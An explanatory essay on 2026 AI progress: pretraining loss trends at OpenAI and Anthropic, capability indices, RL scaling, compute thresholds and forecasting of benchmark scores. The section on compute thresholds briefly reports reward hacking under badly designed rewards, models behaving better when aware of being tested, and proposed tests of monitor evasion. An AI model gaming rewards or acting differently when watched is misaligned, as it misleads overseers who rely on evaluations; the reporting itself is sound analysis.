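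Broad capability scores do not show the same acceleration, which is the strongest reason to doubt it. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as many pages of reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly moves, as it did with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Capability could then have grown steadily if long reasoning drove the gains before 2026 and pretraining has contributed more since. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, but it is plausible enough to make the missing break in the indices weak evidence against the loss figures.

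The drop in 2026 is probably real. The measurement problems could change its size, and some could have made the trend in the years before it look flatter than it was, but none easily explains a fall of more than 0.1 within a year.

### Larger runs, saved-up research or help from AI

OpenAI trained larger models in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used 45 times GPT-4's training compute. We can roughly check whether size alone could explain the differences between GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra by testing whether all three could lie on one curve of the scaling formula, using the corrected exponent of 0.18.

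If GPT-4.5 had three times GPT-4's compute, as Epoch AI estimated, the fall from 0.91 to 0.876 implies a floor of about 0.72. Reaching 0.761 would then take roughly a thousand times GPT-4's compute or more. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, as OpenAI intended, the floor is about 0.81, and no amount of compute would reach 0.761. These numbers are rough, because the exponent comes from general text and may be different for code. But they make it very hard to explain the 2026 models by size alone. Either GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute should have allowed, or OpenAI's methods and data became much better afterwards, or both.

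gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation that includes both, and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then came a model known as Spud, in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied all the improvements it had accumulated, and then made a few quick increases in scale with chips it already had. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves enough time for a large run of three or four months. He doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but he considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

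If he is right, much of the acceleration is a one-off. METR's first segment, which ends in February 2026, would understate the pace of progress because it leaves out research that OpenAI had done but not yet used in a large model, and the second would overstate it because it packs that research into a few months. A single line through the whole period would predict future progress better than the second segment.

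The remaining explanation is that AI models have sped up the research by writing training code, running experiments and improving the data. This would matter most for forecasts, because better models could then produce still better ones. But AI assistance is unlikely to have caused the first drop. If Spud appeared in March 2026 after a run of three or four months, its training began in late 2025, and OpenAI must have chosen most of its methods before that. The much stronger models of 2026 could only have contributed to the later drops, so they may partly explain why the loss kept falling so quickly through the autumn.

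### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own models' losses on December 4, 2026, so these explanations can be tested a second time. Saved-up research and delayed scaling were specific to OpenAI, but a cause that both companies share, such as AI-assisted research, should have bent both curves.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
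| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal notes. Anthropic's losses are about a third the size of OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that its models are better. Loss fell by a similar percentage at both companies, 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. The main difference is that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for years and then dropped, while Anthropic's fell more evenly.

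METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is smaller than OpenAI's. It suggests that part of the difference comes from OpenAI's flat stretch, which Anthropic did not have. The figures 机器之心 lists for released models hardly support its description of Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 (which Anthropic introduced in November, not September as 机器之心 reports). This fits gw's explanation, since a company without a backlog should show no large break.

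Larger training runs also explain less of the progress at Anthropic, where most of the 2026 models were trained with less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better methods.

Loss across Anthropic's unreleased models fell from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. That is a rate of about 0.05 a year, two and a half times the company's long-run average. If AI-assisted research is starting to lower pretraining loss, the effect should appear first in unreleased models like these, but three models in three months are too few to establish a new trend.

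## How much capability comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

Better methods probably account for more of the progress since GPT-4 than extra training compute does. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 40 points above GPT-4's 126. Astra was trained with 45 times as much compute, which explains roughly 15 of those points. The rest came from better data and model designs, reinforcement learning, and letting models reason at length before they answer. This split is a rough calculation that depends on how the index works.

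### How the index works

A single benchmark can only compare models of similar strength. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. ECI uses the same method with newer data.

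The method resembles *item response theory*, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Every model gets an ability, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb from near 0% to near 100% as ability rises.

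The same difference in ability can produce a large or small difference in scores, depending on the benchmark's difficulty and slope. On the original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 19%, 50% and 84%. For WinoGrande, which has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it gives 83%, 89% and 93%.

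The abilities and difficulties aren't known in advance, so a program adjusts all of them together until the predictions come as close as possible to the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks, but two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

The units are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, so ECI fixes two points on the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This makes one unit of the original scale worth about 24 points. A model with 160 points is therefore not twice as capable as one with 80.

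One number also can't describe everything a model does. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The method uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight. The selection of benchmarks also leans towards maths and reasoning. Individual models' scores are uncertain too, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 121 to 130.

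AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, combines public benchmarks with the company's internal ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Scores on the two indices are close but not interchangeable; Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179 on AECI and 174 on ECI. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so AECI comparisons between the companies may favor Claude.

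### Six times less compute each year

To separate methods from compute, Ho and colleagues assume that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute with fixed methods, and b is the quality of the methods. Finding k takes models that differ in compute and share everything else. Three generations of Meta's Llama models come close, and they give an average k of 0.168. By that figure, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of ability, or about 9 ECI points.

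Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach the same ability falls to about a sixth each year.

The yearly gain is very uncertain, with a full range from no gain to fiftyfold. Small changes in k have big effects because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

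If the yearly gain from better methods also applies at GPT-4's scale, a training run with GPT-4's raw compute should match one with a hundred times that compute and GPT-4's original methods after ln(100) / ln(yearly gain) years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a hundredfold gain | Counting from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | never | never |
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 3.3 years | July 2026 |
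| 6 times (central estimate) | 2.6 years | October 2025 |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 1.5 years | autumn 2024 |
| 50 times (top of the range) | 1.2 years | May 2024 |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, was trained with 3.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, yet it scores 145 on Epoch AI's index. Based on the Llama slope, a model built with GPT-4's methods would need about a hundred times GPT-4's compute to score that high. The total gain in efficiency is therefore about 550-fold in two and a half years, or twelvefold a year. This overstates the gain from better methods, because a developer that is catching up can train on the output of stronger models, and a model that reasons at length shifts some of its compute from training to use.

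The Llama slope also gives an estimate of how much of Astra's improvement came from compute rather than better methods. A 45-fold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(45) = 0.64 units, or 15 points, and using each Llama generation separately gives 11 to 18 points. If Astra used ten times more compute than Epoch AI thinks, compute accounts for 24 points, more than half the total. The calculation assumes that compute and methods contribute independently, but a method's gain can vary with scale.

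### Better data and better designs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to break down the improvement in pretraining further. They took published model recipes (such as the network's design and the learning rate) and public collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP.

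The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 public collections covered far more of the web, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick the text most likely to improve a model. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

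Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a better recipe helped about as much with old data as with new.

The two factors multiply to 44, or a little under twofold a year over six years, far below Ho and colleagues' sixfold a year. Some of the difference arises because Patel and Han tested only public methods and pretraining, while Ho and colleagues scored finished commercial models, including those with heavy RL. Scale may also matter. A run of 10^19 FLOP uses about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute, and there are good reasons to doubt that the ratio between data and recipes holds for large models.

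Careful filtering probably matters more for small models. They have little capacity, so poor text displaces something useful, while a large model may be able to absorb it without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Developers now train some leading models on up to a hundred times more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's rule recommends, and with a heavily filtered collection they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that this much repetition works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

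By contrast, the experiment probably understates the contribution of better model designs, because much of the research on them went into making large runs possible. In a big network, the adjustments to the parameters can become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, and the chips can run out of memory. A technique that prevents these problems may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP but be essential at 10^25, and the experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

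Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, training text that models write. If it can't replace good human text, they expect pretraining progress to stall, because filtering a fixed supply of text can improve it only up to a point. They have no particular evidence that this is happening.

### The same loss, very different models

The clearest evidence that methods matter after pretraining is Kaplan's comparison of models with similar losses. 机器之心 and Faisal report his figures:

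| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses are comparable only within each company.

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower than it. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, sets a rough minimum for what the model can do, but no maximum. RL may have made a model much more capable than its loss suggests.

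o3 scores 18 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index. Judging by the Llama slope, a gain that large would take almost a hundred times more compute if methods stayed fixed, which is about the increase that used to separate one GPT generation from the next. The estimate is rough, and the figure could easily be anywhere from 50 to 600 times.

RL takes compute too, and long answers take more compute every time someone uses the model, so these pairs don't show a gain without extra compute. They also don't separate the effect of RL from that of long reasoning, because o1 and o3 had both. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained 3 points over its predecessor without long reasoning, so some improvement is possible without it.

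### What reinforcement learning and long reasoning add

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A problem with twenty dependent steps may need more than one token's worth of computation, but a model that writes down its intermediate results can use them in later steps. A longer answer also gives the model room to check a result, find a mistake and try another approach.

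GPT-4 could write out its steps, but it often gained little from doing so at length. Reinforcement learning makes the extra length useful. If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, training makes checking more likely, along with any other habit that raises the score. This works best in maths and programming, where a computer can grade millions of attempts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) gets much less information from each token than pretraining does. In pretraining, every token provides a correction, whereas in RL a model may write 10,000 tokens and receive only a single pass or fail. If it passes one time in a thousand, it learns almost nothing from most attempts, and if it always passes, it learns nothing from any of them.

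Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute so far, M is the compute needed to get halfway from R to A, and B controls the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Its pass rate is 40% after those 10,000 hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 4 percentage points.

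Some choices of method raised the performance ceiling of a reinforcement learning (RL) run, while many others only changed how fast the run approached it. Short experiments can therefore mislead, because the method that leads early may have the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues could still predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part. That run used at most about a fiftieth of GPT-4's training compute, so it doesn't show whether these findings hold for the much larger RL runs of 2026.

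Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL improves performance little for the compute it uses. In OpenAI's charts of o1's results on AIME, a maths contest for American school students, accuracy rose with both RL compute and inference compute, but a tenfold increase in inference compute raised it about twice as much. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord combined this with estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. By these estimates, matching that improvement through RL would take about a million times more RL compute.

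At first, scaling up RL improved models at little extra cost, because RL was a small share of the training budget. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run more than five times as expensive, so Ord expected progress from scaling RL to slow down.

There are two good objections. First, Ord's slope comes from one model family on one contest, and it holds the RL method fixed, although Khatri and colleagues' curves show that a better method can raise the ceiling on performance. Second, the results of RL also depend on the training tasks. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each a kind of task with its own scoring, and adding good new ones can teach a model skills that more compute on the existing ones would not.

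The slowdown has not appeared in ECI scores. The best score rose by 13 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12 in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. This is evidence against an early end to the gains, but much weaker evidence against Ord's claim about cost, because developers may have kept up the pace by spending much more on RL. Pretraining was also improving again by 2026.

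### The acceleration of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose faster once reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

The April date is a little early for this explanation, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. But the method for finding such breaks is imprecise. When Ho and colleagues tested it on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

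Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's task lengths and a combined maths index, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

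The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests how well models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent RL on such restricted conditions. If so, RL may mainly improve the kinds of work that developers train for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show up in its results.

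The other three measures all depend heavily on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement between three independent measures would be.

Several things changed at almost the same time in 2024, including RL, long reasoning and inference compute. Comparing companies may help separate the effects of these changes from more general causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, argues that the 2024 acceleration in progress happened only at OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025. On this view, each company had one acceleration, perhaps when it scaled up RL, and Anthropic's needs no special explanation such as AI systems helping with the research.

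The scores fit that timing fairly well. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then by 24 points over the following year. The cause is much less clear, because AI assistance with research was also growing in late 2025, and scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

This is harder to interpret because the indices show no break to match the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain found in 2026. In its December 5 note, METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use a long output. According to Techkoll, the argument is also that OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from pretraining and how much from long outputs, and that both ECI and METR's own index let models use output tokens flexibly. The trend in an index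 could therefore stay steady while progress shifted from one source to the other.

This explanation requires gains from long reasoning to have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up. That coincidence would be believable if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reasoning to pretraining. Comparing old and new models under the same small output limit would test the explanation. If METR is right, the 2026 break should appear in that comparison.

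The indices may also be starting to rise faster. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. At the earlier trend of 14 points a year, the score would have reached about 168 in November, but Fable 5.2 scored 174. One model is not enough to establish a new trend, especially when the 90% range for Fable 5 is 159 to 166.

### Consequences for compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that such rules largely assume that AI advances through bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference time.

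The Claude models of 2026 illustrate the problem, since most of them fall below that line. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its pace could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run. The developer would still need compute, but would spend it on experiments, synthetic data and RL.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. That would cover many more of today's leading models, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Any fixed threshold will eventually miss models as capable as those it once covered, but lowering it repeatedly would bring in more and more models that are weak by the standards of the day.

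Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. A compute threshold can therefore still identify developers worth examining, as long as falling below it isn't treated as proof that a model is safe.

Pachocki's proposal to use pretraining loss would account for better data and designs, but it would miss most of what RL adds. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores in unwanted ways.

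His evidence for that is preliminary. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check these figures, including those for models the public can't use.

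## Can a larger model's test scores be predicted before it is trained?

Developers can often predict a larger model's score on a familiar benchmark to within a few percentage points, if the model is trained with less than about ten times the compute of models they have already tested and with the same data and methods. However, scores on many individual tasks follow no clear trend, and forecasting methods help little with tasks that smaller models can't do at all. There is little evidence for longer-range forecasts. The best example is still OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered part of one programming benchmark.

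### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI predicted both GPT-4's final loss and its pass rates on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The pass-rate prediction is closer to what people outside the company want to know.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For each group it fitted the formula

−(average log of the pass rate) = a / C^k

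where C is training compute, and a and k are constants. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models pass each problem in a group 20% of the time at a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and 40% of the time at a thousandth. The formula then predicts 59% at a hundredth, 74% at a tenth and 84% for GPT-4 itself.

The forecasts were close for most of the groups, which is impressive for a thousandfold extrapolation, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But the method uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero. It therefore can't cover problems that the small models never solve, where a forecast would be most valuable.

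*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) gives a reason to expect this kind of formula. If an answer passes only when every token is right, the chance of passing is the product of the tokens' probabilities, and the negative logarithm of that chance is the sum of the tokens' losses. If each loss falls as the same power of model size, so does the sum. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than any other, and that the loss on it can fall to zero. Most programming problems have several correct solutions, so the derivation fits HumanEval only roughly.

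OpenAI also gave an example of a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did. In the task, called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was a good decision. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad one, even if the player happens to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that good bets win and bad bets lose in all the worked examples in the prompt, so a model can wrongly conclude that only the outcome matters. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

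### Going through loss, or straight to the score

Loss is easier to forecast than test scores, so many researchers work in two steps. They predict the larger model's loss from its compute with a scaling law, and then convert the loss into a score. For the second step they usually fit an S-shaped curve to models they have already tested:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − M)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over guessing, M is the loss at which it has gained half of that, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Meta used a version of this formula for Llama 3, replacing the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

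For example, b is 25% on a test with four options per question. If a is 75%, k is 10 and M is 1.0, losses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give scores of 34%, 63% and 91%. If the loss predicted in the first step is 0.05 too high, the forecast score is about 9 points too low in the middle of the curve and 3 points too low near the top.

The second step also assumes that models with the same loss get the same score. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), using models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On 12 benchmarks, the three models' scores fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against loss. But the models shared their training text, tokenizer and basic design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later work in which models with the same loss still had matching scores when their designs and even their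 tokenizers differed, as long as the training text was the same.

When models are trained on different text, which one does better at a given loss can depend on the text used to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two public collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. Reinforcement learning makes loss an even less reliable predictor of test scores, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed.

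The alternative is to skip loss and fit the score to compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with

−log(score) = A / C^α

This formula has the same shape as OpenAI's for HumanEval, but uses the average score on a whole benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

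In a direct comparison, this formula's predictions were off by about 2% of the true score on average, and the two-step predictions by 6 to 7%. The Apple team attributes the larger error to compounding, in which a small mistake in the predicted loss grows when the second curve converts it into a score. The formula's error was larger in the paper's separate results for 12 benchmarks, averaging 4.7% and reaching 13% on LBPP, a programming test.

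These predictions were accurate but did not extrapolate far. The largest runs used about 4×10^22 FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and every model had only been pretrained. The team also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because their results were too noisy. Models trained only on C4 stayed near chance on code and maths, so a forecast for one training mixture can be useless for another.

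### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If a score stays at zero for every small model and then jumps, none of these curves can predict the jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected dozens of apparent cases, calling an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, then did much better. On MMLU, several families of models did no better than guessing when trained with 10^22 FLOP, but clearly better with 3×10^23 to 5×10^23 FLOP.

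Another case shows how easily people can misread scores that stay flat as models grow. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

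*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
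|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Down the table, per-token accuracy rises steadily and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden, because a model that is right 0.08% of the time will usually score zero on a hundred questions. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, but the calculation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

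"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models, result from how answers are scored. It used multiplication and addition problems with GPT-3 models. When wrong tokens were counted instead of perfect answers, the sudden jump in scores became a smooth improvement. When only perfect answers counted but many more test questions were added, even the smallest models scored above chance. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the target exactly. The other gives full credit if the correct option is the model's most probable one, and no credit otherwise.

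This is convincing for arithmetic and similar tasks, and it gives forecasters a good reason to look for partial progress before a strict test can show any. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance. But they couldn't predict from this when the scores would rise.

The strict measure still matters when a smoother one is available. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user experiences the jump from 12% to 82%. The strict score also remains hard to forecast from the smoother one. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.95 but could be wrong by 0.02 either way, the predicted share of perfect answers ranges from 23% to 54%.

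Some jumps in test scores remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two sets of maths word problems all stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On the two exam benchmarks, they saw the same turning point when they scored the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. A developer could only have found this shared threshold by training models that had already crossed it, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

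Some tasks are also impossible for a small model under any scoring rule. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the processing stages that text passes through. This proves that real thresholds are possible, but not that they explain the jumps on ordinary benchmarks. A model can also get around some limits of this kind by writing out intermediate steps.

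Each side of the dispute was therefore partly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the scoring rule explains some sudden changes but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in a model's internal representations during a single training run.

### How many tasks follow a trend?

Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 will answer correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.5. More training may smoothly raise the probability of the correct option while raising that of a wrong option even faster.

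In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) calculated the correlation between training compute and models' results on each question, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that models gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they compared that probability only with those of the other listed options, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

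Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because the effects of probability moving from one wrong option to another don't necessarily cancel out. A gentler scoring rule doesn't solve it either. Schaeffer's 2023 paper used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, to make jumps disappear. In 2024 he and his new co-authors found that it did not restore the lost correlation with compute, so a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

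Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores fell, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Results also changed with the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, partly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

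The two studies chose their tasks and models differently, which helps explain why the 39% figure looks so much worse than the Apple team's small errors. Lourie's group included tasks on which the models showed no trend, while the Apple team chose 12 popular benchmarks, kept one training recipe and dropped runs that scored near chance. A trend can also be missed when the models' losses are too similar, as happened with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one of the experiments that Lourie's group examined. The 39% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a developer who designs the experiments carefully, though predictions for a task picked at random would have larger errors than the Apple team's.

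Prediction gets easier once a run has started. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's scores instead of choosing a formula by hand. The network uses the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens of a test text to predict the scores for the remaining 80%. The token probabilities can help because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

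On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu's group gave it the true future losses. The network's uncertainty estimates were also accurate, with its 80% ranges containing the real score 77.6% of the time.

The small models in these experiments don't differ much on hard tests, which makes a low prediction error easier to achieve. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The method also requires the first fifth of the run to be complete, so it could help a company decide whether to stop an expensive run early, but it can't predict a larger model's scores before training begins.

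### What the best models reach with a given amount of compute

All these studies predict the scores of models that resemble the ones already tested, but a forecaster outside the companies has to deal with hundreds of models built in different ways. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single curve fits them all, because some families of models gain more ability from the same resources than others. Its statistical model gives each family its own starting level in several skills, such as maths and following instructions, and adds the effect of size and training data.

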